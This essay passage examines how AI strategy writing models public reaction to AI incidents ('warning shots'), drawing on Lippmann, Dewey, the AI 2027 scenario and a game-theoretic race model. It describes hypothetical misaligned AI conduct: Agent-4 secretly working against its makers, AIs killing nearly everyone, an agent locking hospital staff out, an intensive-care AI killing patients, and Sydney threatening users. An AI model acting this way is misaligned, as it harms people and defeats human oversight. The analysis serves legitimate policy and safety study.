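# The public as a trigger in AI strategy writing: warning shots, backlash and forecasts of regulation

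## Publics, warning shots and reaction functions

AI strategy writing asks how governments, companies and others will act, and should act, as AI systems grow more capable. Much of it needs a guess about regulation, and the guess often resembles this hypothetical case. An AI agent that runs part of a hospital group's computer network locks the staff out for two days, and several patients die. The story leads the news for a week, polls show large majorities in favour of doing something, and within the year the legislature requires by law a licence for systems of that kind. In this scenario, the public does nothing until the incident frightens it, and its response then depends on how bad the incident was.

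The story assumes that the public matters to AI policy only by reacting to events, an assumption that can be called the trigger view. It usually appears as a simplification, in scenarios such as *AI 2027* or in advice about what to prepare before the first serious accident, and it has a fair amount of merit. Governments find it hard to justify rules against a danger that nobody has yet seen. After an accident they need less foresight, because they can respond to an actual failure. Most people also give AI policy no thought in an ordinary week. Whether the simplification is good enough depends on what it leaves out, which elementary economics makes easier to see.

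### Reaction functions

A reaction function is a rule that gives one party's response to each thing another party does, or to each event. The textbook case is a duopoly, a market with two sellers. Imagine two firms that bottle the same spring water at no cost, each choosing how much to sell without knowing the other's choice. The price is 12 minus the total they sell. If a firm sells x and its rival sells q, the firm's profit is x(12 − q − x), which is largest when

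x = (12 − q)/2.

That formula is the firm's reaction function. If the rival sells 4, the firm could sell 3 at a price of 5, or sell 5 at a price of 3, and make a profit of 15 either way. Selling 4 makes a profit of 16, so the best reply to 4 is 4. The same is true for the rival, so once both sell 4, neither can gain by changing how much it sells.

The formula follows from the firm's aim, which is profit, and the options the market gives it. A firm that instead wanted to sell as much as it could without making a loss would answer 4 with 8, driving the price to zero. Anyone who knows the firm's aim can also work out how its reply changes with circumstances. With a tax of 3 on each unit, the profit-seeking firm's function becomes (9 − q)/2 and its answer to 4 falls to 2.5. An observer who had only watched the firm answer 4 with 4 for several years, and took this to be its habit, would wrongly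 predict 4 under the tax.

AI strategy writing often describes how the public will respond without stating what its aims are. The response isn't derived from what people want and what they can do about it, so nobody can rework it when either changes.

Suppose one firm in the duopoly can commit to its output first and knows that the other will respond according to its reaction function. The leader then does best to sell 6, the follower replies with 3, and their profits are 18 and 9 instead of the earlier 16 each. Others can plan around a party they know only as a reaction function. Some advice about preparing for AI accidents treats the public as the follower. The planners choose their moves and expect the public to supply a predictable push at the right moment. This advice models the wrong game if the public is also making plans.

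### Law as a function of severity

In its barest form the trigger view is

L = f(S),

where S is the severity of an incident, L is the law that follows, and f is a rule under which worse incidents bring more law. The public sits inside f. One could open it up and write alarm as a function of severity and law as a function of alarm, but as long as nothing else feeds into either step the result is the same.

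A simple reaction function has a threshold. For example, incidents might be scored from 0 to 10, with a law passing whenever the score reaches 5. A forecaster who puts the chance of such an incident next year at 20% must then also put the chance of a new law in response at 20%. The forecaster only has to predict incidents, without modelling the politics separately. This simplification is attractive, and it would introduce little error if the politics were roughly constant from place to place and year to year.

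The formula leaves out who has organized, what people want, and what they do when nothing has happened. It implies that two countries that suffer the same accident must get the same law, even if one has a union with lawyers and a drafted bill and the other has only a worried population. Because it treats law as a single quantity, it cannot distinguish a licensing rule for developers from a right to sue or a halt on new data centers, and people may care a great deal about which of these they get. When S is zero, the formula gives f(0), which in most tellings means no law, so a statute that passes in a quiet year has to count as an anomaly or as the late effect of some earlier event.

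Older technologies offer a rough check on the trigger view. *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), from the research group AI Impacts, catalogues events that shaped policy on nuclear power, oil, medical research and other fields. Several entries appear to fit the view closely. The *Exxon Valdez* spilled 10 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989, and the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 phased in double hulls for tankers. In 1972 Americans learned that doctors had for decades left hundreds of black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, untreated for syphilis in order to study the disease, and the National Research Act followed in 1974.

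Other entries fit badly. The catalogue rates the harm from the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 as too small to measure, yet nobody began building a new nuclear plant in the United States for decades afterwards. Regulation was already tightening and utilities had already cancelled many planned plants, so the accident reinforced an existing trend. Covid-19 killed millions, and suspicion that the virus came from a laboratory prompted some efforts to ban gain-of-function research, which gives viruses new or stronger abilities. But by the end of 2023 AI Impacts could find no significant change in policy. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Japan shut down all its reactors and later reopened some, while Germany decided to close all of its own.

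This evidence is thin. AI Impacts cautions that it did not study all the cases closely, and a list of events that people already regard as important cannot show how often a severe event leads to little or no response. The cause of the pandemic is also disputed, which may be enough to explain the weak response. But a few cases are enough to show that severity alone does not determine the outcome.

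A defender of the trigger view could reply that S should stand for perceived severity. Three Mile Island would then score high, and the cases that didn't fit the formula would fit it better. But perceived severity isn't a fact about the accident itself, so the defender would also have to explain why one event frightened people and another did not. Part of the explanation is likely to be that organized groups, which the formula leaves out, were already working on the issue in the first case.

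### Warning shots and related terms

AI Impacts lists half a dozen terms for such events and observes that writers use them inconsistently. In one definition it records, a "warning shot" is a global catastrophe that reduces existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably final) by raising concern about later catastrophes. A "warning sign" is any event that raises concern about such a risk, whether or not it does much damage, and some people use "warning shot" in this sense. A "fire alarm" is an event that makes it common knowledge that the time to act has come and that acting is socially acceptable, so that each person knows this and knows that everyone else does too. A "Sputnik moment" is the shock of finding that a rival country has a technology one's own country lacks, and the usual response is to speed up.

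The definitions of a warning shot and a warning sign include the event's effect. If an event counts as a warning only when it raises concern, then "warnings raise concern" is true by definition, and accidents that everyone dismissed are not counted. It is safer to define a warning shot by what people expect of it, as an AI incident short of catastrophe that is expected to persuade people that a larger danger is real, whether or not it does.

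Political scientists have a related term, the focusing event, which Thomas Birkland's research did much to establish. It means a sudden, harmful, widely noticed event that can push an issue onto the policy agenda, the set of issues officials are seriously working on at the time. A focusing event need not be a warning shot, which leads people to believe that a bigger danger is coming. An oil spill, for example, can get officials' attention without persuading anyone that a worse spill will follow. An event can also change opinion on a technology it had almost nothing to do with. European opposition to genetically modified organisms grew by double digits in many countries between 1996 and 1999. AI Impacts counts mad cow disease among the events behind the rise, even though the disease came from feeding cattle meat-and-bone meal and genetic engineering played no part in it.

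Backlash means a hostile public response to a technology or to the companies behind it. The word is loaded because it presents whatever people are doing as a reaction to something done to them. An organized public consists of people affected by something who have their own groups, leaders, resources and demands. They may react strongly to an accident, but they may also have been meeting about the subject for years before it.

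The catalogue's own account of how events become policy falls somewhere between these last two ideas. Activists use an event to argue that an industry is dangerous, which galvanizes public support and so puts pressure on policymakers. The activists in this account have aims and act deliberately, but the wider public is still described as an amount of support that others mobilize.

### What a public is

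This disagreement is about a century old, and two American books of the 1920s contain most of it. In *The Phantom Public*, the journalist Walter Lippmann (1925) gave what may still be the best defence of the idea of a reacting public. He began by arguing that nobody has time to follow tariffs, railways, sewers and foreign policy at once, not even himself, although public business was his profession. Turnout seemed to support him, since the share of eligible Americans who voted for president fell from about 81% in 1896 to 52% in 1920.

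His main argument does not depend on the public's ignorance. He divided people in any affair into agents, who carry it out, and bystanders, who can affect it only by supporting or opposing the agents. An engineer or a railway manager does specific things, while a voter marks a ballot to promise support to someone who has already written a programme. A public therefore acts by lining up behind one side, so it needs a conflict before it can act. Its members will not foresee a problem much before the crisis is obvious, or stay interested for long after it has passed. The public, he wrote, "will arrive in the middle of the third act" and leave before the last curtain, having decided at most who is the hero and who the villain.

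All of this fits the trigger view, and some of it reads like a description of L = f(S). But the formula leaves out part of Lippmann's theory. He called public opinion a reserve of force for use in a crisis, and said explicitly that it "does not make the law". It can restrain a party that is abusing its power, which gives other people room to settle on a rule. Someone else has to challenge that party first, and someone other than the public has to propose a rule. On this account, an alarmed public with nobody to support would achieve very little.

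In *The Public and Its Problems*, the philosopher John Dewey (1927) defined a public as the people affected by dealings between others, seriously enough that they need some lasting means of controlling the effects. A bargain that affects only the two people who make it is private. His example of how a public forms is the blood feud. An injury was at first the business of the injured man and his enemy. Relatives joined in on both sides, quarrels ran on for generations, and in time those caught up in them saw the common harm and set up procedures for compensation. It would be hard to pick out one killing as the trigger, because the harm accumulated over many of them.

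Recognition and building can each fail. Dewey thought that the people affected by modern industry mostly suffered its effects without being able to trace them to a source. American farmers, for example, borrowed to expand during the First World War at the government's urging, and were left with the mortgages when foreign buyers could no longer pay. He thought they had no more control over this than over the weather. A new public of this kind stays "inchoate, unorganized" for a long time because the political machinery built for older publics obstructs it. There were also too many such publics, overlapping and distracting one another. So Dewey agreed with much of the diagnosis in *The Phantom Public*, and said so in a note acknowledging his debt to it.

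According to the media scholar Michael Schudson (2008), in *The “Lippmann-Dewey Debate” and the Invention of Walter Lippmann as an Anti-Democrat*, later writers turned the two books into a famous debate that never took place. Dewey reviewed *The Phantom Public* and its predecessor favourably, Lippmann never replied to him, and the label “debate” dates from the 1980s and 1990s. Schudson also rejects the picture of Lippmann as a snob who wanted experts to rule. Everyone is an outsider, in Lippmann's sense, on most questions, regardless of intelligence.

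Lippmann held that the public stands outside events by nature, but Dewey thought that better communication and new institutions might remedy its helplessness. Dewey also warned that a government of experts would serve the few unless ordinary people could tell the experts what they needed. Neither book contains a test that would settle the disagreement. Turnout figures show that many people did not vote, which is compatible with either view.

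The distinction between bystanders and agents matters for AI policy. If residents of a county where a company wants to build a data center read about the plan and disapprove, they are a public in Lippmann's sense. If they form an association, hire a lawyer and bargain with the company over water and noise, they become a party to the affair, and his account of what publics cannot do no longer applies to them. Dewey would call them a public in both cases, though not yet a fully organized one, since for him the outward mark of organization is having officials who look after the public's interests. The term "organized public" as defined above is broader than his, because it includes the association before any official has taken up its cause. So even if Lippmann is right about bystanders, L = f(S) could be a poor guide to legislation if enough of the people strategy writers call "the public" have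 stopped being bystanders.

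## The public's part in AI scenarios and race models

*AI 2027*, the best-known AI scenario, treats the public mostly as bystanders in Lippmann's sense. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published it in April 2025 with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. It is a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which automates its own research with a series of AI systems called Agent-1 to Agent-5. China's leading company, DeepCent, is a few months behind. In the autumn of 2027, OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is misaligned (it has goals its makers did not intend) and is working against them. The story then splits into two endings. In "race", OpenBrain carries on and the AIs eventually kill almost everyone, while in "slowdown" it shuts Agent-4 down and rebuilds.

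According to its introduction, *AI 2027* aims to predict accurately and makes no recommendations. Its treatment of the public is therefore part of a forecast, and readers can reasonably ask what that forecast assumes.

### What citizens do in *AI 2027*

The table lists the main places where the public appears. The rows up to August 2027 are based on the early chapters, which Manuel reposted with their footnotes on the Effective Altruism Forum.

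| When | What the public does | Effect on events |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | Many people fear for their jobs, and 10,000 protest in Washington | None mentioned |
| July 2027 | 60% disapprove of OpenBrain and 25% approve; 10% of Americans consider an AI a close friend | None mentioned |
| August 2027 | OpenBrain's net rating falls towards −40% | The White House offers job training and unemployment insurance |
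| October 2027 | After a leak, a "massive backlash"; 20% name AI as the country's most important problem | Congress sends out subpoenas; the White House, already nervous, tightens its control of OpenBrain |
| November 2027 (race) | Most people support negotiating with China | None; the President keeps racing |
| 2028–2029 (race) | People lose their jobs but are content; a few post angry messages | None |
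| Late 2027 (slowdown) | "Immense public pressure", then a growing anti-AI mood | Helps to bring about the slowdown; Congress votes payments to displaced workers |
| Early 2028 (slowdown) | Populists demand stricter controls, and most people want AI to stop | Candidates promise a safety net and toughness towards OpenBrain's leaders |

AI 2027 gives the protest of late 2026 half a sentence, and does not mention who organized it, what the marchers demanded or whether any official met them. It describes the theft of Agent-2 a few months later in more detail. Chinese spies copy the model from 25 servers in pieces of 4% each, slowly enough to avoid a spike in network traffic, and finish in under two hours. A footnote breaks down the 250 insiders who know what Agent-2 can do by employer and job, including ten officials from the Department of Energy.

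Governments, companies and spies in the story make plans that succeed or fail. The White House wiretaps OpenBrain's employees, prepares to take over the data centers of trailing companies and asks the Pentagon how it might attack Chinese ones. Citizens mostly feel afraid, disapprove and answer pollsters. The push for immediate regulation in July 2027 comes from OpenBrain's American competitors, who want to slow it down. They fail because the company already has the President's support. According to a footnote, Congress and the courts are too slow, too divided or deferential to the President, and too poorly informed to stop OpenBrain either.

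The October 2027 leak in *AI 2027* comes closest to the trigger view. A whistleblower gives the *New York Times* an internal memo about Agent-4, the public hears of the system for the first time, and a backlash follows at once, helped along by Chinese and Russian propaganda bots. But the leak doesn't determine the outcome, as L = f(S) would imply, because the same leak and backlash come before both endings. A committee of company leaders and officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other, a difference of two members' votes. *AI 2027* attributes the vote to slow down to public pressure and the members' own fears of misalignment, which suggests that the public could matter a great deal at that moment.

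They do not describe how the pressure reaches those two members. No group lobbies them, and no legislator comes to them with a bill and the votes to pass it. The backlash occurs in both endings, so it cannot by itself explain why one committee slows down and the other does not. A reader who wanted to make the slowdown more likely would learn that public anger helps, but not how the public could act on it.

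One group of ordinary people, OpenBrain's employees, does get its way. After the leak, the White House considers replacing the company's chief executive but backs off after "intense employee protests". The employees' influence is a little surprising, since AIs do most of the company's research by then. But they share a workplace and want one specific thing, which makes them the nearest equivalent in the story to an organized public.

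Even in the slowdown ending, the public outside OpenBrain is disorganized. Some people want AI shut down and others want to race faster, while activists talk about a universal basic income and open source. In the scenario's words, people "can't agree on an exact complaint", and Congress responds with a few payments like those made during the Covid pandemic. Dewey would have called this public inchoate. Its one remaining formal channel is the presidential election of November 2028, and by March of that year AI is voters' top concern. The Vice President campaigns on having kept OpenBrain from building a dangerous superintelligence (an AI far better than the best humans at every intellectual task). OpenBrain builds a superintelligence in April, seven months before the election.

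In the race ending, the public's opposition dissolves within weeks. China offers large concessions for a treaty in November 2027, and most Americans favour talks, but the President ignores them because the United States is winning. By the holidays the mood is "incredible optimism". Agent-5 later manages the loss of jobs so skilfully that people are happy to be replaced. There is a reason for this last step, since a superhuman adviser to the government could presumably buy off much of the discontent. It also means the public never gets a second chance to act on what it wanted in October.

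### The authors' reasons

Secrecy is one reason the public plays a small part, since people can't object to Agent-4 if they have never heard of it. The summary of *AI 2027* predicts that as superintelligence approaches, the public will probably not know what the best systems can do. By its account, the public is already some months behind, and a few months will make an enormous difference once AIs automate AI research.

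Secrecy explains well why nobody outside OpenBrain worries about misalignment before the leak, but it explains less well why they do so little about anything else. It hides the danger that most concerns the authors, while the public in the story is mainly worried about jobs. By October 2027 AIs in the story do a quarter of the remote-work jobs that existed in 2024, and the people who held those jobs would know that without a leak. OpenBrain's computing campuses, spread across the country, had already cost $100 billion by late 2025 and drew two gigawatts of power. When diplomats in the story discuss how to monitor a treaty, they count on major data centers being "hard to miss", so people living nearby would presumably notice them too.

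*AI 2027* also expects events to move very fast. The AI Futures Project, the organization behind it, answered critics a few weeks after publication in a blog post, *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*. The policy analyst Anton Leicht had argued that backlash would help to slow AI down. The project replied that most of the development in the scenario happens out of public view, and that the intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AIs build better AIs, takes only about a year. It added that companies would not need public goodwill to keep their funding for that long, because private demonstrations would satisfy investors, who had already valued the start-up Safe Superintelligence at $30 billion before it had made a product.

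If takeoff is as fast as the scenario describes, this reason deserves more weight than secrecy does. In the scenario, the first AI that outperforms the best human programmers arrives in March 2027, and full superintelligence follows nine months later, in December. Founding an organization, agreeing on a demand and getting a bill through a legislature usually takes longer than that. But the argument applies only to groups founded after the alarm. A union or residents' association that already had members, money and a drafted bill would be one of the few bodies outside government able to act in time. If anything, a fast takeoff makes it more important to know who has organized beforehand.

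The AI Futures Project also doubts that AI would rise far among the public's priorities. It expected only 4% of Americans to name AI in Gallup's "most important problem" poll in 2027, apparently before the leak, even though AIs could by then hack autonomously. Climate change had scored 1% in the month before its post. The host of the YouTube channel *AI Explained* thought the forecast underestimated discontent with AIs that could hack, while the writer Max Harms thought that the public would not take even very advanced models seriously and that AI companies would be more popular than in the story. The AI Futures Project replied that OpenAI's net approval was already −24 and would get worse as people lost their jobs.

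These positions are compatible, since people can dislike a company without ranking it among the country's main problems. But the poll measures the attention of bystanders, and even four per cent of American adults is about ten million people, a thousand times as many as march in Washington in the story. Their influence depends on which organizations or movements they have joined.

### The likeliest story and the likely outcome

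The last reason is that a scenario leaves out events that are more likely not to happen. *AI 2027* describes roughly what its authors consider the single most likely course of events (the mode). A blogger called Yitzi wrote an alternative in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protest delay the intelligence explosion into the next decade, and the AI Futures Project agreed that this could happen. If a crash, a war and public unrest each have a 30% chance, all three stay out of the story, although at least one of them probably will happen. The median date for advanced AI given by the authors is somewhat later than the scenario's.

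If the three shocks are independent, which is this report's assumption and not the source's, the chance that none of them happens is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, and the chance of at least one is about 66%. The story without shocks is still the most likely single story by a wide margin. A story with unrest and no other shock has a probability of 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 15%, and Yitzi's version with all three has less than 3%. A forecaster who picks the most likely story will therefore leave out public unrest, and a reader who plans only for that story will be planning for something that probably won't happen.

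Assuming independence makes only a modest difference unless the shocks are strongly linked. If a crash raised the chance of unrest to 60%, while the overall chance of unrest stayed at 30%, the chance of at least one shock would be 59%. Stronger links would lower that figure further, to 30% if all three shocks always came together.

The mode, or single most likely story, also depends on how finely the forecaster divides the alternatives. Suppose organized opposition could slow AI development in ten separate ways, such as a strike, a successful lawsuit or a halt on data center permits, each with an independent 20% chance of happening. The most likely single story contains none of them, even though the chance of at least one is about 89%. A forecaster could therefore be nearly certain that some kind of opposition would occur and still write a most-likely story without any.

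Listing unrest alongside a crash and a war also treats it as an event from outside the AI race with a fixed probability. This may be adequate for a war over Taiwan, although AI is one of the motives for that war in the story. It seems less adequate for organized opposition, because its chance of success would depend on where companies build, whose work they replace and what they offer in return.

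An obvious remedy is to write several scenarios, as the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, did in *Advanced AI possible futures*. In one of them, "Plateau", AI progress stalls for lack of data, and by 2027 people run smaller and cheaper models locally, adapted to their own languages and communities. The scenario has two endings. One brings resilience, trust and wide access. In the other, open systems get out of control, cyberattacks follow, trust collapses and a backlash reshapes the digital world. Society plays a larger part here than in *AI 2027*, because the plot includes AI's effect on communities and a backlash can change the outcome, though the backlash still comes only at the end, after the cyberattacks.

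Proposals for avoiding the race tend to involve the same actors as the stories about it. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July on a plan for a deal between all major world powers, with a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, so that development would take perhaps a decade instead of a year. States would sign the agreement, and multiple companies in multiple countries would carry it out by scaling up slowly and safely. This arrangement is natural for a treaty, but somebody would still have to make governments want one, and some race models suggest that fear of disaster would not be enough.

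### Why the cost of disaster cancels

The clearest such argument comes from the May 2026 draft of Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a game-theoretic model of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all the intellectual work humans can. Each of the model's two players must decide whether to deploy first. Tan has the United States and China in mind, and cites Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) among the strategic analyses that treat safety testing as a delay America cannot risk.

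Let V be the value of AGI, c the cost of deploying it, p the probability that it turns out safe, and D the loss each player suffers if it does not. The player who deploys first, the leader, gets most of the value, and the follower gets a share s, which Tan takes to be close to zero. Their expected payoffs are

Leader = (1 − s)pV − (1 − p)D − c

Follower = spV − (1 − p)D.

The term for disaster, (1 − p)D, is the same in both lines, because a catastrophe would hit both players no matter which of them caused it. A player deciding whether to lead or follow compares the two payoffs, and the term drops out. Leading is better whenever V exceeds

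c / ((1 − 2s)p).

D does not appear in this threshold. A disaster twice as bad would leave the decision exactly where it was.

Suppose c is 10, p is one half, D is 100 and s is zero, so that the threshold is 20. If AGI is worth 60, the leader's expected payoff is 30 − 50 − 10, a loss of 30, and the follower's is a loss of 50. Each player would rather lose 30 than 50, so each tries to deploy first, though both would be better off if nobody deployed. Doubling D to 200 raises the losses to 80 and 100, but the advantage of leading is still 20.

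A player who could simply leave the race would deploy only if the leader's payoff was positive, which here means V must exceed 120. When V is between 20 and 120, both players race to deploy even though they expect deployment to leave them worse off. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". A worse disaster (a larger D) widens the region by raising its upper limit without changing the lower one.

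The result depends on the assumption that if one player waits, the rival deploys at once with the same chance of disaster, so waiting is no safer. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a country that holds back survives if its enemy also holds back. Waiting is then worth about zero, so the loss from disaster still affects the choice, and a more terrible war makes a first strike less attractive. Tan also discusses a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which players choose whether to race before the race has begun, and cooperation becomes stable when the loss from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first. So the loss from disaster cancels out for players who are already certain that the other side will go ahead. If either had a credible way to stop, fear of disaster would again affect the decision.

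### What a warning shot does to the race

Tan concludes that a warning shot would not make either player change course. The examples include an AI trading agent that sets off a global financial collapse and a grid-management system that cuts the power to hospitals. Such an event might persuade both players that D is larger than they thought, but D has cancelled out, so it does not affect their choices.

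It could even make them hurry. Suppose each player believes its own safety work is better than its rival's, as the heads of several AI companies have suggested of themselves in public. Write p₁ for the chance a player gives to its own system being safe and p₂ for the chance it gives to the rival's. With s at zero, the advantage of leading becomes

p₁V − c + D(p₁ − p₂).

The last term, which Tan calls the "saviour premium", is the benefit of keeping a more careless rival from deploying first. It grows with D, so the players most frightened of a disaster become the most eager to deploy. In the numerical case, if a player puts its own chance at 0.5 and the rival's at 0.45, its threshold falls from 20 to 10. If a warning shot then raises D from 100 to 150, the threshold falls to 5.

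This argument assumes that people learn from an accident how large a disaster could be. They might equally learn that failures are more common than they believed, which would lower p and raise the threshold. With the original numbers, a fall in p from 0.5 to 0.25 raises it from 20 to 40, so two players who would have raced for a prize of 30 would both prefer to wait. In the model, then, a warning shot could slow the race without any new law, by making the prize look less attainable. The size of this effect is uncertain. If the winner takes everything, V may be so large compared with c that no plausible change in p matters. In the example, the players would still race for a prize of 60 even after the fall in p.

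To slow the race more reliably, Tan argues, somebody has to change the payoffs. One way is a liability T that falls only on a leader whose system proves unsafe. The follower's payoff stays the same, so the new cost doesn't cancel, and with s at zero the threshold becomes

(c + (1 − p)T) / p.

In the example, the threshold is 20 + T, where T is the liability. A liability of 100, equal to D, raises the threshold to 120 and closes the suicide region. A liability of 200 raises it to 220, the point at which deployment becomes worthwhile for the two players combined. Tan's "double liability rule" sets the liability at twice D because each of the two players would lose D.

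Tan proposes collecting the money in advance, as a bond or in escrow. A company that deployed without an independent safety certificate would forfeit it, whether or not anything went wrong. Tan concedes that nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin, so the exact rule makes sense only for survivable disasters. Even a sum smaller than D would narrow the region, but not close it. Tan also proposes sharing the prize. If the follower received about 45% of the value in the example, the threshold would also reach 220, and with an equal split neither player would gain anything by deploying first.

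### Who would impose the liability

Tan writes that a warning shot will work only if it is severe enough to make players and regulators install such measures. This brings back L = f(S), with a threshold. The paper has shown that the players do not respond to the severity of a disaster, but it then relies on a regulator who does. The section on liability introduces this regulator with "Suppose there exists a regulatory authority". The regulator has no payoffs and no reason to act, and the two players are sovereign states, which have no authority above them.

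The players could bind themselves by treaty, and in the example both would gain, since mutual restraint is worth zero and racing means a loss of 30 or 50. The treaty would have to carry penalties, because a promise to pause doesn't change the payoffs on its own. Verification alone is not enough either. Tan expects it to calm the early part of a race, when each side can see that the other is far from ready, but to set off a sprint when one of them gets close.

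The paper's conclusion comes close to naming another candidate, civil society. It refers to *The Narrow Corridor*, a 2019 book by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. A footnote explains the book's argument that liberty survives only while civil society grows strong enough to keep pace with the power of the state. In the main text, though, Tan replaces civil society with AI safety research, which has to keep pace with AI's capabilities.

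Adding civil society back to the model is not difficult. A state isn't one player, since the officials and executives who decide to deploy are a small fraction of the people who would suffer from a disaster. Residents, workers or voters could penalize those decision-makers for a reckless deployment through lost elections, lawsuits or refused permits. The penalty would fall only on the leader, so in the model it is a form of T and would not cancel. Public pressure on the committee in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* could be working this way.

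Public backlash can deter decision-makers only if they expect it before they deploy. Tan wants the money in escrow for the same reason. A public that reacts only after a disaster provides little deterrence beforehand, and none if the disaster kills everyone. Decision-makers would find it much easier to take into account a group with members, lawyers and a record of punishing officials who ignored it.

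Political pressure in one country could delay deployment in both, contrary to the usual objection that it would just let the other country win the race. Tan considers only a liability that would fall on whichever player leads, but the same numbers can be used for a one-sided case. Suppose American decision-makers face a political penalty of 10 and their Chinese counterparts face none. The American threshold rises from 20 to 30. China could now deploy first at any value between 20 and 30, but it would expect a loss from doing so, and it no longer has to fear that America will deploy before it does. Its best course is to wait until the value is close to 30.

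This holds only if China can see that the American constraint is real and expects it to last. It also assumes that AGI isn't yet worth deploying for its own sake. Once the value passes 120, the unconstrained player will deploy regardless of what its rival does, and opposition in the other country can only affect who comes first.

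## When an AI incident is taken as a warning

In Tan's model, the players know at once what an accident means, but real people have to work out what happened before it can alarm them, and they watch one another as they do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote the best-known essay on this problem, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017).

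Yudkowsky starts from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who had students fill out a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students responded 75% of the time when they were alone, but only 10% of the time when they sat with two actors feigning indifference. Latané and Darley also tested eight groups of three students. If the students in these groups had decided independently, at least one would have responded in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³), but in five of the eight nobody did, even when the smoke made them cough.

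The usual explanation for why people in a group fail to react to signs of danger is that nobody wants to look panicky. Each person tries to seem calm while checking how the others are reacting, and the others seem calm too. A fire alarm solves this problem by making the danger common knowledge, even though most alarms are false and smoke under a door is stronger evidence of fire.

Yudkowsky argues that there will be no such alarm for AGI, because people will be able to dispute every sign of it. When Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people mostly learned that a machine could play chess without much general intelligence. Some had expected computers to win at Go only when AGI was near, but after AlphaGo won, anyone could argue that Go had also been easier than it looked. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) reprinted a passage that describes the alternative to acting without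 an alarm: "Not act until it’s too late to help much, in the best case".

The essay is about how near AGI is, and its argument applies only partly to accidents, because patients' deaths are harder to explain away than a game of Go. But people can still disagree about why the patients died. One of the essay's early readers added that people obey fire alarms largely because schools have drilled them since childhood, so an alarm's effect depends partly on preparation. A contributor to the online discussion *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* proposed something like a drill for AI, in which officials would agree in advance to treat a particular event as a tipping point. Someone would have to ask them for that commitment and hold them to it.

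### Near misses

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern took the argument further in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* (2024), writing that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Gwern's example is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened to kill users or report them to the police. Sydney could do neither, so many people found the threats funny. Microsoft patched the behaviour, and users made memes of it and set it to music. Gwern argues that people who demand a warning shot before they will worry about AI deception are asking for an AI that tries to deceive and fails, and that such an attempt will usually look amateurish.

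A near miss consists of an attempt and a failure, and people can treat either as the important part. Some conclude from the close calls of the Cold War that nuclear war nearly happened, and others that the safeguards worked. Gwern thinks that people with a reason to carry on will usually prefer the second reading. Many industrial accidents follow a series of small faults that did no harm at the time and that staff had learned to ignore. Investigators find these warnings easily only because they know that an accident followed. This is another reason to be careful with catalogues of past warnings like the one from AI Impacts.

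Gwern uses the term only for events in which nothing bad happened, a narrower definition than the one used here. His point is strongest for near misses, but it also applies to accidents that kill people, because the deaths do not show what caused them or whether worse accidents will follow.

### What people need to know beforehand

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, argued in May 2025 that a warning shot works when it gives people information they already know would confirm that AI is dangerous and needs urgent action, when they can recognize it quickly, and when it points to an appropriate next step. Her own example was the release of ChatGPT. She had followed debates about whether a machine could ever use language like a human, and had settled views about what it would mean if one did. When she saw it happen, she quit her job in another field, and she started PauseAI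 US some months later. By her account, she had done most of the thinking before the release.

A small calculation shows why the first condition matters so much. Suppose two people both put the chance that AI is seriously dangerous at 10%, and then read that a model lied to the people testing it. One of them thinks such a report had an 80% chance of appearing if AI is dangerous and a 20% chance if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, that person's estimate should rise to

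(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2),

or about 31%. The other thinks chatbots imitate human writing, lies included, so that the report was 80% likely in either case. That person's estimate stays at 10%. They read the same news and started from the same estimate, but only one of them received a warning. Campaigners who explain what a dangerous system would do are trying to shape these expectations before anything happens, and so are companies that explain why odd behaviour is normal.

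Elmore also described how an accident could fail as a warning. In her scenario, an AI that controls machines in intensive care decides that costs and suffering would be lowest if the patients were dead, and kills several thousand of them. Unlike in the hospital story that introduced the trigger view, the public doesn't learn at once that an AI was responsible. The news comes out one hospital at a time. The first explanation to reach the national press is a power cut, and another hospital blames a faulty software update. Reporters write about the poor state of medical technology, and one family suspects that somebody murdered their relative. By the time investigators find the cause, many people have settled on another explanation or lost interest. Some then ask whether those patients should have been kept alive, and the country debates end-of-life care. People worry less about the next such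 case because they have already heard of one.

The story is invented, and a reader may doubt that several thousand deaths would stay confusing for so long, since hospitals keep records and families hire lawyers. But the confusion only has to last until most people have moved on. The essay *Warning shots* gives a reason to expect more confusion than in the past: political groups now get their news from separate feeds and "live in different realities". A finding that one group accepts might then never reach another.

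Some of Elmore's readers thought she had attacked a weak version of the idea. Few serious advocates expect a disaster alone to achieve their goals, and many keep proposals ready for when officials are paying attention. *Preparing for a warning shot* makes the better version of the argument, that pauses, deployment restrictions and mandatory oversight may become open to discussion only after a concrete incident has changed which concerns seem reasonable.

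That claim is compatible with hers. Elmore wrote that what campaigners get from a warning shot will be "directly proportional" to the work they have done to prepare people. Taken literally, this means that an event's effect is preparation multiplied by severity, so there is no effect if either is zero, and doubling preparation would achieve as much as doubling severity. Elmore runs a group that does this kind of preparation, so she has an interest in the conclusion, and her main evidence is her own experience. But she is surely right that campaigners should work on preparation, since they can do so without hoping that anyone gets hurt.

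### Eight criteria

In 2026, researchers who favour a halt to frontier AI development proposed a longer list. They asked what would make a warning shot lead to effective action against superintelligence, and named eight criteria:

- likely, so that there is a real prospect of the event happening at all
- timely, so that it comes while prevention is still possible
- visceral, so that people notice it and it makes an impression
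- sudden, since people get used to gradual change
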